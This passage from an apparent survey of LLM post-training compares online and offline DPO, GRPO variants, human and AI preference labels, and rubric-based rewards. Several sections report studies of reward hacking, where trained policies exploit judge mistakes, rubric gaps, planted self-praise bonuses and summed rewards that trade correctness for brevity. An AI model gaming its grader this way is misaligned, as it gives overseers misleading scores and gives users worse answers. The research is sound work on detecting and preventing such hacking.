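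Lanchantin and colleagues defend the benchmarks by saying that their rankings correlate highly with users' preferences. That correlation comes from comparing existing chat models, most of which were not trained against Athene-RM-8B. It may be weaker for a policy trained for 1,500 steps to score higher with a similar judge. Using two judges helps a little, but both came from OpenAI, and their results for online DPO on AlpacaEval 2 differed by 20 points.

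The benchmark is also nearing the limit of what it can measure. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares GRPO with DPPO, a variant that limits each update differently. Trained using DPPO with a public reward model and Anthropic's dialogue data, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 80.9 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, the highest score on the community leaderboard. Few people would conclude from this score that a model that small gives the best answers available.

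Other kinds of evaluation can limit the problem. Guo and colleagues used human evaluators, who preferred online training by a wide margin, so at least some of the advantage is probably real. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) uses five benchmarks, including IFEval, in which a program checks whether the model has followed explicit instructions. The paper also includes a control run with random rewards, which helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of training itself.

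### Part of the benefit without new responses

Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and colleagues tried to get some of its benefit from stored pairs. Like Swamy and colleagues, they had noticed that a separate reward model scores responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. Their method, DP3O, first trains a reward model on the stored pairs, then uses its predictions to soften the labels for DPO. If the reward model gives the labelled winner a 70 per cent chance of being preferred, and labels and predictions have equal weight, DPO trains the policy towards a probability of 85 per cent instead of 100. Pairs with a close predicted preference therefore change the policy less than pairs with a clear one.

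They tested it on Anthropic's dialogue prompts, with Pythia 2.8B as the policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each win rate below is the average of two comparisons, one against the starting model's responses and one against the preferred responses in the dataset. The last two columns show the results when the researchers flipped some of the labels.

| Method | Training time (hours) | Win rate, original labels (%) | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
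|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.92 | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 1.55 | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 2.67 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO's. In this experiment, DP3O closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO, and took 42 per cent less time than iterative DPO. Iterative DPO's win rate rose from 61.8 to 72.7 per cent in its third and last round, so a fourth might have widened its lead. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O beat offline DPO by 2.5 points with Mistral 7B and 1.1 points with Llama 3 8B. These gains are small compared with those from fresh responses at Meta.

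In the noisy runs, with 45 per cent of the labels flipped, iterative DPO got worse in every round and ended up beating its own starting model only 17 per cent of the time. Choosing winners at random would probably have done less harm. When Fu and Xue swapped half of the labels in their experiment, the policy stayed at about 50 per cent against its starting point. The two experiments used different models, but they also introduced the noise at different stages. Fu and Xue swapped individual labels after a good reward model had assigned them, so the errors followed no consistent pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained the reward model itself on bad labels. It then consistently applied any false pattern it had learned when it picked the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt.

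DP3O suffered less because a badly trained reward model tends to give predictions near 50 per cent, and these soft labels hardly change the policy. Iterative DPO labels one response the winner and the other the loser even when the preference is this weak. Developers could also use soft labels in iterative DPO, but the experiment did not test this.

### Using ranks instead of scores

GRPO has a related weakness because its advantages depend on the size of each score. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the scores with ranks. The highest-scoring response in a group gets an advantage of 2 and the lowest gets −2, with the others spaced evenly between them. Choi, Saha and colleagues argue that reward models learn from comparisons, so their rankings should be more reliable than the distances between their scores.

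In the earlier example of the grieving user, the four replies scored 2.0, 1.0, 30 and −1.5, where the 30 is a gross overestimate of the padded reply. Standard GRPO gives the best reply, which scored 2.0, an advantage of −0.46, so training makes it less likely. GOPO gives it 0.67, so training makes it more likely. Both methods still push the padded reply up the most, because ranking limits the size of a scoring error but doesn't detect it. Another drawback of ranking is that GOPO would treat the order as just as meaningful if all four scores were within a hundredth of a point of one another.

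Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with GOPO and GRPO on summaries and chat, sampling eight responses per prompt. They used GPT-5 to compare the two methods' responses at the same training step. The 8-billion-parameter GOPO model won 52 to 61 per cent of comparisons on summaries and 46 to 59 per cent on chat, where results were often close to an even split. GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps, and its responses at that point were about as good as those of the finished GRPO model.

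Some of that speed may come from larger updates. With eight responses per prompt, the rank-based advantages make the random part of each update about 31 per cent larger, according to a formula in the paper, and the policy moves away from the reference model faster. Both methods used the same learning rate, so a GRPO run with a higher one would have been a useful control. The paper has no DPO run either. GOPO makes GRPO more like DPO by ignoring how far apart two scores are. Online DPO and GRPO performed almost equally well at Meta, which suggests that ignoring these distances does little harm when they come from a learned reward.

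### What fresh responses cost

In fully synchronous training, the policy cannot update until every response in the batch is finished. If eight machines each write one response, and seven take ten seconds while the eighth takes a minute, the machines are busy for only 27 per cent of the time on average. Lambert notes that keeping training exactly on-policy slows it substantially, and that perfect synchronisation is technically impossible.

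Semi-online DPO reduces waiting by generating responses for several steps in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues expect the saving to grow with the number of steps and to matter most for large models, where generating responses takes up a larger share of the compute, but they did not measure it. They used 32 GPUs for training and 8 for generation. They also point out that a DPO update needs only two responses per prompt in memory, while GRPO needs the whole group. DPO must still generate and score the responses it discards.

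Asynchronous training runs generation and training at the same time, so a response may come from an older version of the policy. *DORA* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, which is to cap the number of updates between that version and the current one. The system also records the probabilities under which each response was generated, so that the policy-gradient loss can correct for the difference. DPO is better suited to this setup because its loss makes no assumption about which model wrote the responses. Lanchantin and colleagues consider the theory unclear for GRPO, because the usual proof for PPO relies on a separate advantage for each token and GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole response.

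Developers can avoid some of the waiting without using old responses. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) passes each response to the trainer as soon as it is finished, while the rest of the batch is still being generated. Training remains strictly on-policy as long as the weights stay the same until the whole batch has been processed. Accepting some staleness can save a lot of time. With the corrections that Huang and colleagues propose in *Stable Asynchrony*, asynchronous training matched synchronous training on a long tool-use task and was 2.5 times as fast, though that task had a checkable reward. With a frozen reward model, a few steps of delay should add little to the error, since the labels it was trained on are already much older than the responses.

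Fresh responses are much more expensive when the model has to take actions such as web searches to produce them. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions on the web. Fifty steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They list no search fees for offline DPO, but this appears to leave out the searches the model made while producing the stored examples. Those examples can be reused in later experiments, whereas every online run incurs new search fees. A model that writes letters of condolence needs no searches, so online training mainly adds the computing time to write and score new letters.

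## Human labels compared with AI labels

Developers who replace human labellers with an AI judge usually change other things too, such as the age of the labels or the instructions for judging. Isolating the labeller's effect requires people and the judge to label the same pairs, with the rest of the training unchanged. Few experiments do this, and the experiment that introduced AI feedback did not.

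### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant to avoid harmful replies without human labels of harm. Anthropic's previous assistant had learned from human labels, and it often answered sensitive questions with replies like "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. The researchers wanted the new assistant to explain its objections instead.

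The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised each answer according to a written principle, drawn at random from a list of 16, then rewrote the answer. They repeated the criticism and rewriting up to four times per prompt and trained a fresh model to imitate the rewritten answers.

That model then wrote two replies to each provoking prompt, and a language model chose the less harmful one. It too followed a randomly drawn principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. This produced 182,831 AI comparisons about harm. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on both sets and ran on-policy reinforcement learning against it. People still supplied over 40 per cent of the labels, and they also wrote the principles.

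In about 18,000 comparisons of the various models, crowdworkers found the new assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels of harm, and only slightly less helpful. It was almost never evasive. But the two assistants differed in more than who labelled their training data. The researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were harmless, whereas the older human labels came from workers who had picked the less harmful reply. The assistant trained on human labels had therefore learned a different goal from the one in the test. It also lacked the first stage of training on rewritten answers. The study shows that an AI can label harm well enough to train a harmless assistant, but not that it does so better than people given the same instructions.

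The judge's labels also caused problems. When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and training on them made the replies more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped. After too much training, most replies to provocative prompts contained stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### The same pairs with a different labeller

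Lee and colleagues came much closer to changing only the labeller. They used existing pairs of summaries from OpenAI and of helpful and harmless dialogue from Anthropic. For each task, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google model from 2023. They then used each reward model to train a policy with on-policy reinforcement learning, starting from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the smallest model in the family. The baseline was the same model before this training.

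Human raters ranked the responses without knowing which labels were used in training. The table gives win rates in per cent, before and after correcting for length.

| Task | Comparison | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | AI labels over baseline | 71 | 59 |
| Summaries | Human labels over baseline | 73 | 61 |
| Summaries | AI labels over human labels | 50 | 47 |
| Helpful dialogue | AI labels over baseline | 63 | 61 |
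| Helpful dialogue | Human labels over baseline | 64 | 61 |
| Helpful dialogue | AI labels over human labels | 52 | 50 |

Neither kind of label was significantly better on these two tasks. For harmless dialogue, raters instead marked each response as harmful or harmless, because many responses were equally safe. They rated 64 per cent of the baseline's responses harmless, compared with 76 per cent after training on human labels and 88 per cent after training on AI labels. The judge's instructions may have matched the final raters' idea of harm better than the older human labels did, but the experiment did not test this.

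Human and AI labels can tie because neither kind works. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither produced a meaningful improvement over the baseline after the correction for length. An AI judge also helped choose which checkpoint of each policy the raters saw, which could have favoured the AI labels slightly.

#### A small judge and direct scores

Lee and colleagues then replaced the large judge with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the same size as the policy. The small judge matched human labels on summaries 62.7 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the large one. Raters still preferred the resulting policy to the baseline 68 per cent of the time. After the length correction, the figure was 59 per cent, the same as with the large judge.

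The small judge produced a better policy when it rated each new response directly instead of through a reward model. The resulting policy beat the baseline 74 per cent of the time and the policy trained through a reward model 60 per cent of the time (56 per cent after the length correction). Direct scoring removes the reward model's mistakes and keeps the scores up to date, and the experiment cannot separate these two benefits. On helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, yet the trained policy still beat the baseline 66 per cent of the time, which fits the view that judging a response is easier than writing one.

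### How much comes from a stronger model

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, suggested that AI feedback might have helped many open models mainly because it came from a stronger model than their earlier training data did. These models had first learned to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from GPT-4. If this explanation is right, imitating GPT-4's answers would work as well.

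The experiments used several families of open models and prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. To test AI feedback, each model was first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences between answers to the rest. This usually raised the win rate by more than ten points over imitating GPT-3.5 alone. But imitating GPT-4's answers to all the prompts, without any preference training, did as well or better for every model. When the first stage already used GPT-4's answers, adding GPT-4's preferences helped little or not at all. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4 as the source of both answers and preferences.

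The test seemed to favour AI feedback, because the same model supplied the preferences and judged the results. The researchers suggest that the trained models' own answers were too weak to learn from. In a toy simulation with 100 possible responses, they placed a teacher's responses around the 80th percentile of quality and a student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher worked better than learning from correct preferences between the student's responses, almost none of which were as good as the teacher's.

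The experiment may understate the value of AI feedback because it tested only one round of DPO on fixed pairs. With new pairs in each round, the student could compare better and better responses. But a lack of good responses doesn't fully explain the result, because each pair already included an answer from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, those answers were good, yet the preferences still added little. DPO may have struggled to use the answers because they were unlike anything the student would write. Tang and colleagues also found this problem with stored responses from a strong policy.

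The judge may also have favoured answers that resembled its own. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert cites evidence that language models prefer their own output. A model that imitates GPT-4 could therefore score higher when GPT-4 is the judge.

Lee and colleagues' results partly address the objection. They never tried imitating the large judge's summaries, so imitation might have matched some of the gain in their main experiment. But imitation cannot explain the gain on helpful dialogue when the judge and the starting policy were the same model. The objection also does not affect their comparison of human and AI labels, because both arms started from the same demonstrations. Imitation does not help a developer who already has the strongest model, either. Sharma and colleagues make only the "limited claim" that replacing people with an AI in the usual RLHF recipe may be a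 poor use of the AI. They expect AI feedback to work if the pairs include good enough responses and the labels are accurate.

### How often judges and people agree

Raw agreement can look impressive when one answer is much more common than the other. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of three experts on 75.3 per cent of comparisons between research plans, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it on 73.9 per cent. Their kappas were much further apart, at 0.44 and 0.27, because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which these figures imply was about 56 per cent for GPT-5-Thinking and 64 per cent for Gemini.

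The best standard for judging AI labels is how often people agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge decided whether chatbot replies broke particular rules of conduct. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) classifies how a model treats a claim after a user disputes it. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses a five-point scale to rate how far a response supports restricting a right.

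| Task | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rules of conduct | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 |
| Disputed claims | κ = 0.52 | κ = 0.54 |
| Limits on human rights | 80% with one rater, 62% with the other | 56%, κ = 0.43 |

In all three studies, the judge agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, or more often. Those studies used ratings of single responses rather than preference pairs, but Lee and colleagues found much the same with pairs of summaries. Their large judge agreed with people on 78 per cent of pairs, and people agreed with one another on an estimated 73 to 77 per cent. The comparison favours the judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident.

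#### The same score with different errors

An AI judge and a person can agree with other people equally often but make different kinds of mistake. Suppose each person departs from the majority view at random on 15 per cent of pairs. Two people then agree 74.5 per cent of the time. A judge that follows the majority except when the better letter of condolence is the shorter one, which happens in 15 per cent of pairs, also agrees with any one person 74.5 per cent of the time. A vote among many people would remove nearly all of their errors, but asking the judge again would produce the same errors.

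Lee and colleagues had an AI judge write 16 explanations for each pair, with some randomness, and averaged the verdicts. Agreement with people fell from 78.0 per cent to between 72.8 and 76.2 per cent, depending on the amount of randomness.

Agreement with human preferences is also an unreliable guide to how good the trained policy will be. A better prompt raised the judge's agreement with people from 76.1 to 78.0 per cent, and raters preferred the resulting policy 59 per cent of the time. But the reward model trained on the labels from that prompt was less accurate on held-out human preferences, at 74.2 per cent against 77.9. Lee and colleagues conclude that finding out how useful a reward model is requires training a policy with it and having people assess the result.

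### Where judges and people differ

Judges tend to be stricter than people on harm and on expert work. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) checked a judge against human labels of hate speech and found 86.4 per cent agreement. The judge flagged 92 per cent of the text that people called hate, but people agreed with only 82 per cent of its flags, so it flagged about 12 per cent more text than they did. In the research-plan study, judges almost always agreed when experts said that a plan failed a requirement, but they also failed plans that the experts passed, probably because the experts gave credit for partly meeting a requirement. A policy trained on such a judge might learn to spell everything out.

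AI judges tend to be less decisive where people disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) allowed models to answer that a question about a court opinion was hard to decide. They gave this answer more often on questions that divided the human annotators, and these answers accounted for most of their disagreements with people. A judge that must pick the better of two responses cannot answer this way, although probabilities near 50 per cent can preserve some of the uncertainty.

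Who the human labellers are sometimes matters more than whether the labels come from people or AI. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) asked a senior researcher, linguistics students and several language models to label evaluative language. In every category, the models agreed with the senior researcher more than the students did. Labels also depend on whether annotators score responses or rank them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that scores for two responses conflicted with a direct ranking of them in 60 per cent of comparisons, for both people and AI.

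Training on either human or AI labels risks producing persuasive but false answers. Lee and colleagues read the summaries and noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details when the policy trained on AI labels did not. For example, one summary gave the writer's age as 20, which the post never mentioned. The policy trained on AI labels wrote run-on sentences more often. However, a blind comparison of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

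Cultural differences are harder to assess from these studies because they used so few human labelers. The human-rights study, for example, relied on two graduate students in machine learning. An AI judge can agree with both of them and still be wrong about what a family in another culture would find comforting in a letter of condolence.

### A few human labels among many AI labels

Simply pooling human and AI labels may not help. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both, and the resulting policy beat the baseline 71 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Later methods instead select which pairs people should label.

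In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first have GPT-4o label every pair, then train a reward model on those labels. They keep the labels that the reward model's scores strongly support and automatically reverse those that the scores strongly contradict. People label the next most doubtful pairs. They then retrain the reward model, repeating the human labels several times in the training data so that the AI labels do not outweigh them.

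On held-out pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data, this raised accuracy from 74.7 to 89.6 per cent with human labels for 6 per cent of the data. On Reddit summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 88.0 per cent with human labels for 7 per cent. Without new human labels, five rounds of the same procedure barely changed accuracy from its initial 75 per cent. The next table gives the win rates, in per cent, of DPO policies against their starting model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

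| Labels used for DPO | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for random pairs | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for chosen pairs | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| Human only | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The chosen pairs made a larger difference on dialogue, where GPT-4o's labels alone had not improved the policy. Xu and colleagues think their method beat a full set of human labels because it also filtered out noisy labels.

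The method is weakest when the judge makes the same error consistently. If GPT-4o always rates longer letters higher, the reward model learns to do the same and its scores match the labels, so those pairs look safe and people seldom see them. The method includes a human check of the pairs that look safest, but this check covers less than 0.1 per cent of the data and is meant to catch only gross misunderstandings.

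In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead look for errors by comparing the reward model's preferences with human labels. Annotators check a small set of reply pairs, using search engines to verify factual claims. The researchers train the reward model on AI labels and test it on the human-checked pairs. For each pair it gets wrong, they fetch up to eight similar pairs from a large unlabelled pool. A group of language models labels these, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. Testing against human labels can expose a preference for longer replies that the AI judge and the reward model share, provided the human-checked pairs include cases where the shorter reply is better.

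After eight rounds, the researchers filtered tens of millions of public pairs without further human work and kept 26 million. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 79.3 per cent over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in their comparison, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8 per cent. On the benchmark of real human preferences, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.6 per cent and GPT-4o scored 67.7 per cent. These scores come from fixed sets of responses, not from training a policy.

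### Cheap labels in every round

Lee and colleagues estimated in 2023 that labelling a pair of summaries cost 67 cents with a human and 6 cents with an AI, including a second AI call with the summaries in reverse order. The gap has since widened because model prices keep falling relative to wages. At Lambert's 2026 prices, labelling the 48,000 pairs in one of Lanchantin and colleagues' online runs would cost less than $480 with an AI judge and at least $48,000 with people. Using people would also mean pausing training at each step until they finished labelling.

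Developers can spend the savings on more labels or on newer ones. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested the first option by training classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok. With 3,800 labels from each source, classifiers trained on the better AI labeller's labels did as well as those trained on human labels, or slightly better. A larger set of 24,774 AI labels cost a tenth as much as the human labels. Three of the four classifiers did better with this set than with the human labels, and the fourth did worse.

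Newer labels are probably more useful to a policy that is still changing. If a frozen reward model overrates three-page letters, an AI judge can mark them down as soon as the policy writes them. Direct scoring had an advantage in Lee and colleagues' experiment, and raters strongly preferred online AI feedback in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Both results fit this explanation, but neither experiment isolates the age of the labels.

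Fresh labels from the same judge cannot correct its bias, and the bias compounds if the reference model is updated along with the policy. Suppose 10 per cent of letters have headings before training, headings make no difference to quality, and the judge scores letters with headings 0.1 points too high. With β at 0.1 and a fixed reference model, the optimal policy under the judge's scores uses headings in 23 per cent of letters, regardless of the number of training rounds. If the reference model is replaced by the latest policy after each round, and each round reaches its optimum, the share rises to 86 per cent after four rounds.

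Fresh AI labels therefore work well when the main danger is an outdated reward model, but poorly when the judge has a strong bias of its own. Developers can find out which problem they have by paying people to label a few hundred of the latest pairs in each round. Suppose people choose the letter with headings in 55 per cent of 400 pairs and the judge chooses it in 65 per cent. If the two disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the standard error of that ten-point gap is about 2.4 points, so the bias would be clear. At a dollar a label, the check would cost about $400.

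## AI judges and written rubrics as the reward

An AI judge is cheap enough to score every response during training, as one did in Lee and colleagues' direct-scoring runs. Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for each prompt. A rubric makes the judge's standards easier to inspect, but it gives the policy a fixed list to exploit.

### From a list to a score

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turn a rubric into a reward with the formula

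reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

A strong language model writes the rubric and labels each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). A response earns the points for a pitfall by avoiding that mistake. The table applies these weights to two replies to the user who cannot bring herself to open her late father's letters. The first is "I'm so sorry about your dad. It must be hard even to look at his letters. What was he like?" The second is "I acknowledge your father's death. I also acknowledge the unopened letters. You need not open them now. Please describe your father."

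| Criterion | Weight | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the death | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions the letters | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her the letters can wait | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Invites her to talk about him | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids legal advice she didn't ask for | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | 3.9 in total | 3.2 / 3.9 = 0.82 | 3.9 / 3.9 = 1 |

The judge has applied every criterion correctly, but the colder reply wins because no criterion covers warmth. GRPO would make such replies more likely. A judge can also misapply a criterion, for example by counting "these things take time" as telling her the letters can wait.

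### What a rubric adds to a plain rating

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 responses per prompt and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one experiment, they trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and tested on 1,000 others. In the rubric runs below, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating, which generally worked better than adding up criterion scores with fixed weights.

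| What the judge used to rate each response | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The response alone | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about eight points alone, and twelve together. Much of the benefit probably comes from the knowledge the judge gets from the reference answer or from the strong model that wrote the rubric. Using the same criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing a rubric for each one. Rubrics helped small judges most.

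GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models as well as training them, so some of the gain could come from learning that judge's mistakes.

A rubric can also be used to choose the preferred responses for DPO. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote two responses to each of 130,000 instructions from WildChat. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family scored both responses on every item of a checklist, averaging 25 ratings per item, with help from small programs on items that code could check. The researchers kept the 40 per cent of pairs whose scores differed most on some item and trained on them with offline DPO. The table compares the result with DPO on pairs chosen in other ways.

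| Who picked the winners | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard, corrected for style | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 71.4 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model (27B) | 69.5 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Judge with checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The checklist did best on FollowBench and InFoBench, which test whether a model meets detailed instructions. The reward model did better on the two benchmarks of general requests, so the paper's title overstates the results. Those two benchmarks may favour the reward model because their AI judges share some of its biases, but a checklist also has less to check when a request states few requirements.

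### How policies exploit the judge and the list

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured the share, by weight, of the judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected.

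With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. The scores the weak judge gave kept rising, but the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Outdated labels cannot explain this over-optimisation, because the judge scored each response as the policy wrote it.

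The judge wrongly gave credit about equally often to responses that met only part of a criterion, responses that only implied the required content, and responses that covered the same topic without making the specific point. The stronger judge made these mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

Gaps in the rubric harmed the trained model's answers even with the stronger judge. In medicine, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the panel rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

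About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9 per cent rewarded accuracy or the absence of unwanted content. A policy could therefore increase its reward by adding material, whether or not the material was correct. Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation, and they trained each configuration only once. No human checked the panel's verdict, but AI judges usually favour longer answers, so the panel's preference for the shorter ones is hard to attribute to that bias. HealthBench scores did not reveal the problem, probably because the benchmark's criteria also mostly reward inclusion.

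#### Planting a bias in the judge

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a bias in the reward to see how quickly a policy would find it. They trained Qwen3-4B against a judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to find.

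How soon the policy began exploiting a bias varied widely. On health questions, it began exploiting the bonus for blessings around step 68 and the bonus for self-praise around step 460. It exploited a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses, because training on real quality also made that feature more common. This pattern is only suggestive, since there were six runs.

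The self-praise bias was the slowest to appear and did the most harm. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 per cent, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A developer who had tested that judge for 400 steps would have seen little wrong. General benchmarks can also miss the damage. In the instruction-following runs, the self-praising model scored 10.5 per cent on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the model trained without a planted bias.

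### Adding several rewards together

A rubric score is a sum, so the policy can make up for failing a hard criterion by meeting easy ones. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) showed how strong this effect can be, although its rewards came from programs instead of an AI judge. The policy received one reward for answering a mathematics problem correctly and an equal reward for keeping the answer under 200 tokens.

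Qwen3-4B solved 63.4 per cent of test problems within four attempts when trained on correctness alone, and wrote 310 tokens on average. When trained on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, it solved 22.0 per cent and averaged nine tokens, only enough for a guess, although its total reward rose. If a full solution is right six times in ten but always too long, it earns 0.6 points on average, while a short guess reliably earns 1 for brevity. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with three possible actions, that GRPO ends up with the easy behaviour from any starting point if the two rewards count equally and each earns credit on its own.

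Giving brevity a smaller weight did not reliably help. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the model solved 21.3 per cent. This is partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels out the brevity weight on hard problems. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one is short, the short one gets an advantage of about 2.6 whether the bonus is 0.1 or 0.5.

Their remedy pays the bonus only for correct answers:

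reward = C · (1 + λB) / (1 + λ),

where C is 1 for a correct answer, B is 1 for a short one, and both are otherwise 0. With λ at 1, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long one 0.5 and a wrong one nothing. The model then solved 58.1 per cent of problems with answers averaging 175 tokens. To decide which reward should act as the gate, the researchers train briefly on each one alone and choose the one that moves the policy least from its starting point. This picked correctness every time.

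For a letter of condolence, a developer could give no style points to any reply that fails to respond to the user's loss. The judge would have to decide which replies fail, so its mistakes there would do more harm. Li and colleagues did not test such a rule.

### When the policy judges itself

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both policy and judge. They first trained Llama 2 70B to follow instructions, using 3,200 human-written examples, and to judge responses, using another 1,630 examples. In each round of iterative DPO, the model wrote four responses to each new prompt and rated each response three times on a scale with a maximum of five. The responses with the highest and lowest average ratings formed the preference pair. The model trained on these pairs then wrote and judged the responses in the next round.

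The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9 per cent before DPO to 15.4 after one round and 20.4 after two. The model also became a better judge, so the second round had better labels than the first. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off. Training also relied on an outside model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when each round should stop.

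According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a later method called Meta-Rewarding tries to keep the judge improving by having the model also rate its own judgements and training it on those ratings. Its developers argued that a judge that stops improving leads to reward hacking, and they added a separate correction for length.

#### Whether self-preference grows

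Models overrate their own work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that models, including those trained to reason at length, gave their own answers higher win rates than reference judgements did. Asking them to be fair may not help much. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), instructions to be "neutral and unbiased" barely reduced models' preference for job candidates and technologies associated with themselves. The judge's prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) relies on similar instructions to ignore length and order.

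These results come from finished models, so they do not establish that self-preference grows from one training round to the next. A model's general preference for its own answers would also cancel out in Yuan and colleagues' loop, because the same model writes both responses in each pair. The risk is that the model prefers whichever response is closer to what it already tends to write.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses an extreme version in which the reward is the log-probability of the response under the current policy, with no written judgement. If that policy is also the reference model, the formula for the best policy raises each probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales. With β at 1, a policy that offers condolences 60 per cent of the time and a list of steps 40 per cent would offer condolences 69, 84 and 96 per cent of the time after one, two and three rounds. If the list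 had started at 60 per cent, its share would have grown just as quickly. This kind of self-training strengthens a model's existing tendencies, so it helps only if they are mostly right.

### A live judge or a reward model trained on its labels

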